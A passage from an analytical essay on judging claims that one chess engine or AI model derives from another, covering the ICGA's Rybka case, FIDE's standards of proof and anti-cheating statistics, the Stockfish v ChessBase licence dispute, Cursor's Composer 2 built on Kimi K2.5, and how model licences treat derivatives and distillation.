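Riis asked whether anyone had decided in advance how many votes a guilty verdict would need. Levy replied that no number was necessary because the officers were free to disregard the vote, although a result of nine to seven would have influenced them. In his first reply to Riis, Levy said the vote followed the completed report, but he later told ChessBase that the secretariat wrote the report after the vote.

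The secretariat's role in the vote was also unclear. According to *The lie that Rajlich not cooperated*, a page on Schröder's website, Hyatt wrote in the voting discussion that he did not know whether secretariat members should reply, then said he thought Rajlich was guilty, "to start the ball rolling". An investigator who gives an opinion before the others have answered may influence them, even unintentionally.

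The ICGA kept the voters' names secret, except for Ken Thompson, a co-author of Unix. Watkins defended this by pointing out that the ethics commission of FIDE, the international chess federation, also deliberates in private. But that commission's rules (FIDE, *Ethics Commission*) require written reasons and the names of everyone who took part in the decision, and they allow members who disagree to publish their own opinions. The rules protect frank discussion while letting the parties check who judged them.

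### Did Rajlich refuse to defend himself?

Levy listed six dates between 2 February and 9 June 2011 on which he had invited Rajlich to respond. Rajlich could have joined the panel and seen all the evidence, but he refused. He maintained his innocence but did not offer a comprehensive defence. Riis wrote one months later.

*The lie that Rajlich not cooperated* argues that Rule 2 gave Rajlich no duty to cooperate, because only the tournament director could demand the code, and only during the event. The ICGA's later requirement to keep source code for a year suggests that the old rule had a gap. But Rule 2 also required entrants to name other authors when they registered, and an organiser can discover after a tournament that someone failed to do so.

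The other objection is that Rajlich did respond. The page describes emails in which he offered to talk by telephone and called the word "derivative" too vague. He also cited how often engines predicted each other's moves, which bears on the rule's example of programs that play nearly all the same moves. Levy told him this argument missed the point. Rajlich later said he had stayed off the panel because the ICGA had made public accusations, investigated no other engines and "put vocal Rybka critics in charge".

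Levy had written publicly in February that the evidence looked "rather compelling", though he added that he was not yet taking a definite position. Rajlich's reasons for distrusting the panel were understandable, but he could have sent the officers a technical reply. The ICGA was entitled to decide without one, but its statement that he had offered no defence of any kind was too strong.

### What FIDE decided

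In 2012 Rajlich and Whittington complained to FIDE, whose code of ethics applied to the ICGA. The FIDE Ethics Commission (2012) recorded the complaint in its July decisions. It ruled in 2014, and the parties received the ruling in 2015. They were not allowed to publish the full text, and FIDE's *List of Decisions* starts with cases from 2014, so only quoted passages are public.

Chess for All Ages' *The Rybka* (2015) reproduces the main finding of FIDE's Ethics Commission, that the ICGA had violated FIDE's code by imposing a lifetime ban "in absence of a clear statutory basis and without sufficient procedural guarantees". The commission gave the ICGA a warning and invited it to change its statutes.

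The penalty lacked a statutory basis. The ICGA's charter for the investigation allowed bans of any length, but according to one forum participant the ICGA drew it up only in 2011, so Rajlich could not have learned of the penalty from it when he entered the championships of 2006 to 2010.

Hyatt played down the ruling in the forum thread *FIDE Ethics Commission ruling on ICGA/Rybka complaint*. He wrote that the ICGA's only mistake was leaving the penalty out of its rules, so FIDE's three-year limit applied instead. He thought a lifetime ban would be acceptable once the rules mentioned it. His argument addresses the statutory basis but not the procedural guarantees, which would have been insufficient even if the penalty had been in the rules. The published passages do not specify which guarantees were missing.

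The commission left the interpretation of Rule 2 to the ICGA, stating that "no FIDE organ has appeal competence", and dismissed that part of the complaint. It therefore did not decide whether Rajlich had derived Rybka from Fruit, and it left the disqualification in place.

### Three standards of proof

The FIDE Ethics Commission's 2018 *Motivation*, which gives the reasons for banning two human players, distinguishes three standards of proof. A criminal court must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, so guilt has to be the only reasonable conclusion. In a civil case, such as a contract dispute, one side's account only has to be more probable than the other's. Sports tribunals use a standard in between, called comfortable satisfaction, which moves closer to the criminal standard as the allegation and its consequences become more serious.

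The reason for varying the standard is that the two possible errors do different amounts of harm. Let p be the probability that a developer copied, A the harm of wrongly finding against an innocent developer, and B the harm of wrongly clearing a copyist. A finding of copying causes an expected harm of (1 − p)A, and clearing the developer causes pB. The finding is the better choice when

p > A / (A + B).

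If the two errors are equally harmful, p must exceed 50 per cent. If a wrongful finding is nine times as harmful, p must exceed 90 per cent, and if it is 99 times as harmful, p must exceed 99 per cent. Courts do not normally attach such figures to their standards of proof, but the calculation helps to choose a standard that suits the sanction.

| Decision | Suitable standard |
|---|---|
| Ask for training records or run another test | Reasonable suspicion |
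| Require a developer to credit the source | More probable than not |
| Take away a title or grant, or impose a temporary ban | Comfortable satisfaction |
| Ban a developer for life | Close to the criminal standard |
| Convict someone of a crime | Beyond reasonable doubt |

A single investigation can lead to several of these decisions. The ICGA might reasonably have been sure enough to disqualify the versions it had studied but not to ban their author for life.

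### Statistics against human cheats

FIDE has had to decide how much weight to give statistics when it accuses human players of getting moves from an engine. Simply counting matches with an engine is misleading. During the 2006 world championship match, the manager of Veselin Topalov accused Vladimir Kramnik because about 78 per cent of his moves matched the first choice of the program Fritz 9. Most of the 32 moves in question were forced, so any strong player would have chosen them. FIDE's commission later punished Topalov and his manager for making an unsubstantiated accusation.

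Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo (2013), developed a better method. An engine first evaluates the available moves in each position. Regan's model then estimates how likely a player of a given rating would be to choose each one, based on thousands of games by players of similar strength. Adding up the probabilities for the engine's favourite moves gives the number of matches to expect from an honest player. The result is

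z = (actual matches − expected matches) / standard deviation.

In a report on nine games from a 2012 tournament, Regan expected a player rated about 2300 to match the engine on 53.2 per cent of moves. The player matched it on 69.0 per cent. After an adjustment for moves that are not fully independent, the standard deviation was 3.35 points, so the excess of 15.8 points gave a z-score of about 4.7. An honest player would match the engine this often less than once in 800,000 tournaments.

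Regan nevertheless told the Association of Chess Professionals that he treated statistics as secondary to physical or observational evidence. One reason was that if someone suspects a player for beating strong opponents and matching an engine's moves, a second count of engine matches partly repeats the reason for the suspicion. Regan wanted an independent reason to test a player, such as odd behaviour.

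The other reason is the number of players. FIDE's commission noted that about 1,000 tournament performances are published each week. Its anti-cheating committee's guidelines let a z-score of 2.75 count as strong support for other evidence. About 0.3 per cent of honest performances reach that level, or roughly three every week. For a finding based on statistics alone, Regan suggested a z-score above 5, which an honest player would reach about once in 60 years of published games. The committee did not think the system was ready to be used that way.

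The two bans that the commission explained in 2018 were the first FIDE cases in which statistics counted. During a game in 2014, Ivan Tetimov kept his thumb over his left ear for two hours, then let the arbiters inspect only his right ear. The commission wrote that it might have had to acquit him on the physical evidence alone. Regan's main test gave a combined z-score of about 4.5, and the two kinds of evidence together satisfied the commission. Tests with three other engines gave scores from 3.0 to 4.7, so the odds depended heavily on the choice of engine.

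The case against Arcangelo Ricciardi depended less on statistics. In 2015 arbiters found a pendant under his shirt, with wires leading to a small box in his armpit. He called the pendant a lucky charm and would not let them examine it. Nobody proved that the device could communicate, but the commission thought the physical evidence was probably sufficient even without the z-score of about 4.4. Both players received two-year bans.

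A weak statistical result doesn't clear a suspect either. In 2025 FIDE upheld a three-year ban on the grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko, with one year suspended, after arbiters found a phone in a toilet and he confessed to using it. *Three-year worldwide ban for Kirill Shevchenko, Grandmaster title is revoked* (Chessdom, 2025) reproduces the decision. FIDE's Fair Play Commission acknowledged it could not produce statistical evidence against him. One of his games would have passed the threshold on three of eight tests, but the commission accepted it was not allowed to single out that game. An examiner of AI models should likewise avoid reporting only the tests that found a match.

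Regan's caution applies most directly to tests that compare two models' answers, and less to a well-controlled test that compares their weights. Even a weight test needs other evidence to show that the examiner had the right files and which model came first. Records, admissions and leftover identifiers can support a statistical finding that one model derives from another, just as a hidden phone can support a statistical finding that a chess player cheated.

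### From a positive test to a probability

Suppose that one suspect in 50 derives from a certain source model. A test detects 95 per cent of the derived models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the independent ones. Among 5,000 suspects, 100 are derived and 4,900 are independent. The test correctly flags 95 of the derived models and wrongly flags 49 of the others, so

P(derived | positive) = 95 / (95 + 49) ≈ 66 per cent.

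A third of the developers the test flags are innocent, but a judge who heard only that it was "99 per cent accurate" might think a flagged developer almost certainly guilty. Taken at face value, a 66 per cent probability of guilt satisfies the civil standard but is far too low for a ban.

A second test is easier to add if the probabilities are written as odds. Before any test, the odds of derivation are 1 to 49. A derived model is 95 times as likely to test positive as an independent one, so each positive result multiplies the odds by 95:

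- after one test, 95 to 49, or about 66 per cent
- after two independent tests, 95 × 95 to 49, or about 184 to 1, which is 99.5 per cent.

The starting odds still matter after two tests. If only one suspect in 1,000 were derived, two positive results would give odds of 9,025 to 999 that a suspect was derived, a probability of about 90 per cent. An authority that screens every published model should therefore be more cautious than one that examines a suspect because of a leaked document.

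### When two fingerprints count as one

Multiplying by 95 a second time is valid only if the two tests' errors are independent. They may not be if both tests use fingerprints taken from the same weights. For example, if both track the size of the weights from layer to layer, a similar architecture and training recipe can cause false matches in both.

Suppose the second test also flags half of the independent models that the first test wrongly flagged, and 98 per cent of the derived models that the first test correctly flagged. Of the 144 models flagged by the first test, about 93 derived and 24 or 25 independent ones remain. The probability of derivation rises from 66 to only 79 per cent, not to 99.5. If the second test merely repeated the first, the probability would not rise at all.

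An examiner can check for this by running both tests on the same control models and counting how often both go wrong on the same model. This takes a large set of controls, because if each test errs once in 100 models, joint errors may be rarer still. Evidence with different weaknesses is often more useful. A common training recipe can make two models resemble each other, but it would not create a false entry in a company's training log. By contrast, two tests of the weights would both fail if someone had given the examiner a mislabelled file.

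If an examiner chose the suspect because its answers resembled the source's, that resemblance has already raised the starting odds. Treating it as a test result too would count the same evidence twice.

### When the developer should have to answer

FIDE has to prove the offence in its cheating cases. Once it has presented a case that would succeed if unanswered, the accused has to rebut it, and a player who offers nothing will normally lose. Watkins, whom the commission called as an independent expert in 2017, said an accused player could rebut the case by submitting another statistical analysis, challenging the rating that Regan had assumed, or showing that the moves came from preparation at home.

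This arrangement suits AI models because the developer usually has the best evidence, such as training logs and early checkpoints. The developer should have to answer the accusation once the accuser has disclosed a test, its error rate on suitable controls and the result. The claim against Upstage did not meet that condition, because the accuser had not tried the test on unrelated models. Upstage disproved the claim with its records, but a smaller company might not have kept them.

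Accusers have to disclose their methods for this to work, because a developer can't answer an accusation based on a secret test in any specific way. FIDE reports that its commission has since punished Kramnik too, giving him a two-year ban, half of it suspended, for publicly linking other players to cheating. The commission could not properly assess his statistical method because he had not fully disclosed it.

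When a developer applies for a benefit, no suspicion is needed to ask for proof. A government that funds only models trained from scratch can require every applicant to prove eligibility. It should announce this requirement before training begins, so that applicants know which records to keep.

### What silence proves

A developer that refuses to answer may have copied, but it may also want to protect trade secrets, be following a lawyer's advice or distrust the investigators. The programmer of the chess engine List refused to show his code in 2003, and an expert later found no copying in it.

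The weight of a refusal to hand over records depends on how often innocent developers also refuse. Suppose 60 per cent of copyists and 20 per cent of independent developers would refuse. A refusal is then three times as likely from a copyist as from an independent developer. If the odds of copying start at 1 to 49, a refusal raises the probability from 2 per cent to only about 6 per cent. If one positive test of the kind described above has already raised the probability to 66 per cent, a refusal raises it to 85 per cent.

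A developer's silence therefore can't replace a test, but it can add to the evidence from one. It is stronger evidence if the developer had a duty to keep the records and refused a confidential inspection by someone neutral, since few innocent developers would refuse one. Refusing an inspection by a competitor is weaker evidence.

A suspect who does not attend still needs a proper hearing. Neither Tetimov nor Ricciardi attended their hearing in Madrid in April 2017. Ricciardi's lawyer said his client could not afford the trip and offered to have him answer questions in Milan. The commission did not treat the players' absence as proof. It had sent both of them the experts' reports in advance, and at the hearing it asked Watkins to check Regan's work.

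An authority can also punish a refusal as a separate offence, as the ICGA did with List, but the penalty then needs its own rule.

### The right to object in South Korea

The South Korean ministry that dropped Naver Cloud in January 2026 allowed ten days for objections before the results became final. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said each company would learn the reasons for its result, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). The ministry did not publish the individual scores of the teams it eliminated. Originality was a separate requirement, so a team that failed it was eliminated regardless of its score.

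The ministry had refused to consider Naver's late explanation. Deadlines are reasonable in a competition, because without them a team could keep adding to its case after seeing its rivals' models. The objection period still gave Naver a chance to correct mistakes of fact. For instance, it could have disputed Ryu's description of the borrowed weights as frozen, though it could not have disputed that it borrowed them.

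Ten days is enough to point out such a mistake but may be too short to produce new technical evidence. Some query tests take most of that time to run, and an outside expert would first need access to the model. A developer accused of secretly copying weights would need longer to respond than one that disagreed about the meaning of "from scratch".

Rajlich had several months to respond before the ICGA's verdict but could not appeal to FIDE against the finding of copying. FIDE gives its own players 21 days to appeal to a separate chamber, for a fee of €500, and they can then go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. A ministry with a funding timetable may need a quicker process. But it need not stop the whole programme while it considers an objection. The three successful Korean teams started the next phase immediately, because the computers the government had leased for them would otherwise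 have stood idle.

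## Enforcing a licence

A developer can sue over a breach of its licence without waiting for a tournament director or a ministry to act. In July 2021, the Stockfish team sued the German software company ChessBase over two chess engines, Fat Fritz 2 and Houdini 6.

### Two engines built on Stockfish

Stockfish's licence, version 3 of the GPL, lets anyone modify the program and sell the result. Sellers must tell customers that the program is free software and give them the source code, including any changes. Customers may copy, modify and share it.

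ChessBase began selling Fat Fritz 2 early in 2021. In *Statement on Fat Fritz 2*, Stockfish's maintainer, Joost VandeVondele, described it as Stockfish with a few changed lines, such as the engine's name, the list of authors and some parameters. It also had a new neural network, whose weights ChessBase treated as proprietary. Albert Silver had trained the network, which was the only substantial part of the engine that was his own, as with his earlier entry Deus X. He nevertheless said in interviews that he had started "almost completely from scratch".

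ChessBase's owner, Matthias Wüllenweber, admitted the breach in Lichess' *Full Matthias Wüllenweber Interview*, but defended Silver's work. He said Silver had spent nearly a year on the network, which was larger than Stockfish's and had learned more from existing grandmaster and computer games. He also argued that "You can't beat something if you clone it", so ChessBase had agreed to publish the engine only if it beat Stockfish 12.

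That test can't establish originality. Toga was stronger than Fruit, although its author had openly built it on Fruit's code. According to Lichess' *Settlement Reached in Stockfish v ChessBase*, ChessBase had also compared Fat Fritz 2, which ran on the newest Stockfish code, with an older Stockfish, so some of the improvement may have been the Stockfish team's work.

The Stockfish team sent ChessBase a letter asking it to comply with the licence for Fat Fritz 2 and any other product containing Stockfish code. Lichess' *Stockfish vs ChessBase, Round 1* reports that ChessBase then released a new edition with the licence text, the source code and what appeared to be a different and weaker network.

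It was harder to prove that the second engine, Houdini 6, derived from Stockfish. Its programmer, Robert Houdart, had kept the source code secret, and ChessBase had sold the program since 2017. Then someone anonymously posted what they said was Houdini's source code on GitHub. A Lichess developer who inspected it found custom parts, but also more than 1,000 lines that were plainly the same as Stockfish's. Some comments in the code mentioned Stockfish and its predecessor, Glaurung. Wüllenweber thought the two programs shared ideas that Houdart had expressed in his own words.

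An anonymous poster could have added the comments to incriminate Houdart, so the code was weak evidence until someone linked it to the product on sale. The Stockfish team gave the court evidence that the posted code, once compiled, behaved like the commercial Houdini. ChessBase was better placed than its accusers to answer this because it could ask Houdart for the original source.

### How the GPL ends a licence

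Six weeks after first writing to ask ChessBase to comply with the licence, the Stockfish team prepared a second letter about Houdini. In it, the team told ChessBase that the company had permanently lost the right to distribute Stockfish.

Section 8 of the GPL, part of which Fleming (2018), in *GPLv3 'permanent' license reinstatement?*, quotes, sets out when this can happen:

1. Anyone who distributes the program in a way the licence does not allow loses their rights automatically.
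2. If they stop, they get the rights back provisionally, unless a copyright holder explicitly ends the licence for good.
3. They get the rights back permanently if the copyright holder does not notify them within 60 days after they stop.
4. They also get them back permanently if this is the first notice they have received from that copyright holder, for any work, and they correct the violation within 30 days.

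The main legal argument among chess programmers came to be over whether ChessBase had used its one chance to correct a violation. Kappe and syzygy (2022), in *Stockfish vs ChessBase hearing a “meh” affair*, defended the company. Kappe counted a single violation, which ChessBase had corrected in time. In their view, Houdini did not count because neither Houdart, who supplied it, nor ChessBase, which sold it, had done so under the GPL. They held that selling it might infringe copyright but could not violate the GPL.

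The wording of section 8 favours the Stockfish team because it covers any distribution outside the licence's terms, including by a seller who ignores the licence altogether. The first letter had also asked ChessBase to deal with all its products, and Houdini was still unresolved six weeks later, well past the 30 days. Even the correction of Fat Fritz 2 was doubtful if ChessBase never released the network it had built into the original version.

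Syzygy's other, more serious objection is that only two of Stockfish's many authors, Tord Romstad and Stéphane Nicolet, brought the case. If any author can end a company's licence, one developer with a grudge could stop the company from using a program that hundreds of people wrote. Section 8 refers to "a particular copyright holder", which supports the two plaintiffs, but syzygy hoped that courts would read it less literally.

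### The Munich hearing

The District Court of Munich heard the parties on 4 July 2022. The judge issued no ruling but made her provisional views fairly clear. According to Lichess, whose developer attended, she was convinced that Houdini came from Stockfish and said that ChessBase would have to prove otherwise. She also seemed to accept that ChessBase had broken the licence more than once and that ending the licence was a reasonable response. VandeVondele understood from the hearing that a few copyright holders could end the licence.

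Her main concern was how broad a ban should be. A German court order has to be clear enough for a bailiff to enforce, and Stockfish's code changes constantly. A ban on "Stockfish" does not specify which versions it covers or how much of Stockfish's code a new program may contain.

An order about AI weights would be easier to write in one respect, because a published weights file does not change and a cryptographic digest identifies it exactly. But if the order also covered derived models, the court would have the same problem as in the chess case. It would have to specify how much further training, pruning or merging a model could undergo and still be banned, or which test would decide.

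### What the settlement required

The parties settled on 7 November 2022, before the next hearing. ChessBase conceded that it had used Stockfish in both engines in breach of the licence. It agreed not to distribute Stockfish, modified or not, for a year, after which it would regain its licence. Existing customers could keep using their copies. ChessTech's *Chessbase won’t have Stockfish for a year* (2022) reported that the Stockfish team received no damages and that each side paid its own legal costs.

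Doggers's *Chessbase, Stockfish Reach Settlement Over License Violation Claim* gives the fullest account of the other terms. ChessBase had to put notices about Stockfish on its web pages for both engines, appoint a compliance officer and list its products that contain free software. Any later claims about playing strength had to be provable and refer to current versions. If ChessBase broke the agreement, it would pay a penalty to the Free Software Foundation Europe, a charity, so the Stockfish team would not profit from accusing it again.

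The settlement also named an outside examiner, the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit organisation in New York. The Conservancy's *Stockfish* (2022) describes the organisation's task as analysing and approving ChessBase's future source code releases. FSFE's *Copyleft-licensed chess engine wins legal case against proprietary counterpart* (2022) describes it more loosely, as a certification that ChessBase "can seek". Either way, someone other than a rival programmer would check the code. The ICGA had not managed to arrange this for Rybka.

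Going a year without Stockfish hurt ChessBase. The company was about to release ChessBase 17, its main product for the Christmas season, and had to do so without the strongest engine available.

### Whether the network had to be free too

The GPL was written for ordinary programs and does not directly address whether it covers a neural network such as Fat Fritz 2's. Silver had trained new weights, so the network did not derive from Stockfish's network in the sense used for AI models, but it ran inside a program derived from Stockfish.

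In the original version, ChessBase had built the network into the executable file. VandeVondele argued that the GPL requires a seller to release everything needed to build the program, and that nobody could rebuild that file without the weights. This holds even if weights cannot be copyrighted, because the duty arises from the copyright in Stockfish's code. Syzygy, who defended ChessBase on other points, agreed. The argument is weaker if the engine loads the network from a separate file when it starts, since the network could then count as data, like an opening book.

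The settlement closed this gap, but only for ChessBase. Doggers reports that any network ChessBase offers for use with Stockfish must carry the GPL or a compatible licence, whether the network is compiled into the program or loaded while it runs. The court never decided whether the GPL itself covers a separate network file, so another company could still argue that it doesn't.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

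On 19 March 2026 Cursor, a US company that makes a popular programming tool, launched the coding model Composer 2. The announcement presented the model as Cursor's own and named no other developer. Users soon spotted a model identifier in the program's network traffic that pointed to Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5. One of them asked in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* why the company had not credited Kimi, as Kimi's licence required.

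Cursor confirmed within days that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor was using the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an "authorized commercial partnership".

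According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, Cursor tested several possible base models and chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights. Cursor continued pretraining it on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks, updating all the weights. Composer 2 is therefore a derived model by any definition that depends on where the weights started, however much Cursor improved it. Cursor used the same base for the next version, Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

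Kimi K2.5 has a standard permissive licence with one added condition. If a commercial product has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month, its maker must "prominently display “Kimi K2.5” on the user interface". The condition also covers derivative works. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, announced in November 2025 that its revenue exceeded $1 billion a year, or more than $80 million a month, so Cursor was almost certainly above the revenue limit.

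That does not prove a breach, because a separate agreement can replace the public terms. Moonshot's statement implies that one existed, although neither company has published it. The agreement might have waived the display clause or left it in force. Moonshot's public licence for its next model, *Kimi-K3*, now waives the display requirement for anyone who uses the model through a "certified inference partner".

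### Responsible under one rule, bound by another

Robinson's figure also shows that a safety rule and a licence can treat the same model differently. If training the base model took C operations, a quarter of the total, then Cursor's own training took 3C, nine times the European Commission's threshold of C/3.

If a specialised coding model counts as general-purpose, Cursor would therefore be the provider responsible for its changes under the AI Act. The licence has no such computing threshold. Its conditions apply to derivative works, however much computing power a developer uses to modify the original model.

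The two results are compatible, but a company could easily mislead people by citing one rule when asked about the other. Cursor estimates that it did three quarters of the training for Composer 2. That is a good reason to hold Cursor responsible for the model, but it does not justify leaving out Kimi's name. The estimate also does not measure how much of the model's ability came from each stage of training.

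### What model licences count as derived

Licences for published models disagree about distillation. The table compares the newest Llama model, two generations of Google's Gemma and the newest Kimi model.

| Licence | Copy with further training | New model trained on its answers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Derivative work | Probably not a derivative, but still covered | Put "Llama" first in the name; for a derivative, also display "Built with Llama" and include the licence |
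| Gemma before version 4 | Derivative | Derivative, if meant to perform similarly | Include the terms, pass on the use restrictions, mark changed files |
| Gemma 4 (Apache 2.0) | Derivative, if copyright protects the weights | Not mentioned | Include the licence, keep notices, mark changed files |
| Kimi K3 | Derivative work | Not mentioned | Keep notices; large companies must display the name, and large hosting businesses need a separate agreement |

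Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) does not define "derivative works". It separately requires developers who train a model on Llama's answers and distribute it to put "Llama" at the beginning of the model's name. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that such a model does not need the "Built with Llama" label because it might not be based on Llama at all. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences were stricter and prohibited using their answers to train other models.

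The naming rule is easy to check, but developers don't always follow it. DeepSeek named one of its models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, although the licence of the Llama model it started from required "Llama" to come first. Google, by contrast, asks developers to leave "gemma" out of the model's name and mention it in the description (*Gemma model variant naming & attribution guidelines*).

Google's older *Gemma Terms of Use* have the broadest definition of the four. A "Model Derivative" includes any model made by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights or answers "in order to cause that model to perform similarly". The condition about purpose protects a developer whose web data happens to contain text by Gemma. If Google ends a developer's licence, the developer must delete all their derivatives, which could include a distilled model that contains none of Gemma's weights.

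Google abandoned this approach for Gemma 4, which it released in April 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence (Google, *Gemma 4*, 2026). A developer who distils Gemma 4 has no duty to mention it.

By contrast, when Moonshot published K3's weights in July, its new licence added a condition for businesses that sell access to language models (Willison, 2026). If such a business and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in a year, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. The licence exempts internal use, but only if the company does not make the model, its outputs or its "underlying capabilities" available to others. Releasing a student model distilled from K3 might make those capabilities available, so the exemption might not apply. The licence addresses distillation no more directly than this and does not define it.

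### What a claim can rest on

When the Stockfish team ended ChessBase's licence, further distribution became infringement, whatever ChessBase had agreed to, because copyright protects program code. A model developer can't be sure of having the same right over a model's weights. Copyright generally requires human creative choices, and an automatic process sets every weight in a neural network. Developers can argue that people chose the data, the architecture and the training method, but those choices shape the weights only indirectly, and it is not clear that they make the weights anyone's expression.

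If copyright does not protect weights, a licence can still work as a contract. Meta's and Google's terms both state that anyone who uses the models accepts the terms. This gives the developer a good basis for a claim against a company that downloaded a model directly and clicked to accept. The claim is weaker against someone who got an unlabelled copy from a third party and never saw the terms. A contract claim may also bring only compensation, which is hard to calculate for a model that anyone could download for free.

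Trade secret law does not help with weights that their developer has published, but it can apply to leaked ones. In *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, legallayer argues that only people who own a product outright have the right to reverse-engineer it, and that a customer of a paid service whose terms forbid distillation has only "possession with strings". One difficulty with this argument is that US law counts breaking a duty of secrecy as improper, but a promise not to build a competing model is not a promise of secrecy.

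A Chinese court has protected a model's weights under unfair competition law. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, developed a model that turns photographs into comic-style pictures. Douyin sued Yiruike, the company behind the camera app B612, for using the model's architecture and parameters. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment for Douyin under Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, not copyright law, National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reported. The court held that a model's structure and parameters "constitute competitive interests" that this law protects, according to China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025).

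Unfair competition law suits claims over copied weights because Douyin did not need a contract with Yiruike or proof that the weights were a creative work. But the two companies competed for the same users, so a developer would have a harder case against a researcher or a company in another market. The ruling also gives little support to a claim about distillation, in which the copyist takes neither the structure nor the parameters. In 2013, the ICGA had similarly limited exclusion to derivatives close enough to be unfair competition.

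### Which remedy fits

Attribution is the easiest remedy and often the right one. It would have resolved the complaint about Composer 2 on the first day. But it only works if the licence specifies where the credit goes. Meta says, for example, that it would not accept a mention of Llama as prominent if it appeared only on the last page of a four-page article. ChessBase's packaging for Fat Fritz 2 named Stockfish, but Wüllenweber conceded that hardly anyone saw it because people read the articles on the website instead.

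When a developer breaches the GPL, releasing the source code restores the rights that users lost. This remedy has no real equivalent for most AI models. None of the four licences in the table requires a developer to publish the weights of a modified model, so Moonshot could not have used Kimi's licence to demand the weights of Composer 2. Even the GPL does not require a company to share its source code if it only runs the program on its own servers, because that duty begins when the company distributes a copy.

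Ending the licence is much harsher, and its effect depends on how easily the company can replace what it loses. ChessBase had no engine of equal strength to replace Stockfish. A company that has retrained a model at great expense would also lose that work, because its improvements are useless without the base model. Ending the licence may therefore be too harsh a penalty for a missing credit, and a period for correcting a first mistake, like the GPL's 30 days, would make it fairer. The Llama 4 licence and the older Gemma terms have no such period and allow the developer to end the licence after any breach.

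Withdrawing a product works best while its maker still controls the copies. Stockfish's *Our lawsuit against ChessBase* recounts that the team's letters led to a recall of the Fat Fritz 2 DVD and an end to sales of Houdini 6 before the lawsuit. A company can switch off a hosted model in minutes. If it has published the weights, it can take down its own page but can't withdraw the copies that others have downloaded.

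### Who can bring a case

Normally only the owner of the rights can enforce a licence. For Stockfish that meant its programmers, who were unpaid hobbyists. They relied on donations and needed 16 months to reach a settlement. A company usually owns all the rights in its model, which avoids the dispute over whether a few authors can act for the rest. A merged model may have several parent models with different owners, and each owner could sue over its own model.

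People misled about a program's origin have less power than the copyright owner. Customers who paid for Fat Fritz 2 without knowing that Stockfish was free had reason to complain, but they were not parties to the Stockfish developers' lawsuit. In the United States, the Software Freedom Conservancy has tried to establish that buyers can enforce the GPL. It sued the television maker Vizio as a purchaser in 2021, arguing that the GPL is a contract meant to benefit users. In Germany, competitors and recognised consumer associations can sue over misleading advertising. This would cover a false claim of originality, even if the copyright owner did nothing.

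A model's owner may well choose not to enforce its licence. Moonshot had a commercial relationship with Cursor and gained publicity from Composer 2, so it had little reason to enforce its display clause. Business customers could still want to know which company's model they were using, for example because of a government ban on Chinese models. The licence does not protect that interest, because the model's owner can waive any condition.

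A public authority cannot enforce a private licence, but it can require developers to name the models they built on, whether or not the licence does, and can punish a false answer. The US Federal Trade Commission can also go beyond fines and order a company to delete models. In 2021 it made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models trained on users' pictures without proper consent. The same remedy might suit a company that sold a copied model as its own work, if the deception harmed customers. It would be excessive for a company that credited the original model late, as Cursor did, and a correction would be enough.
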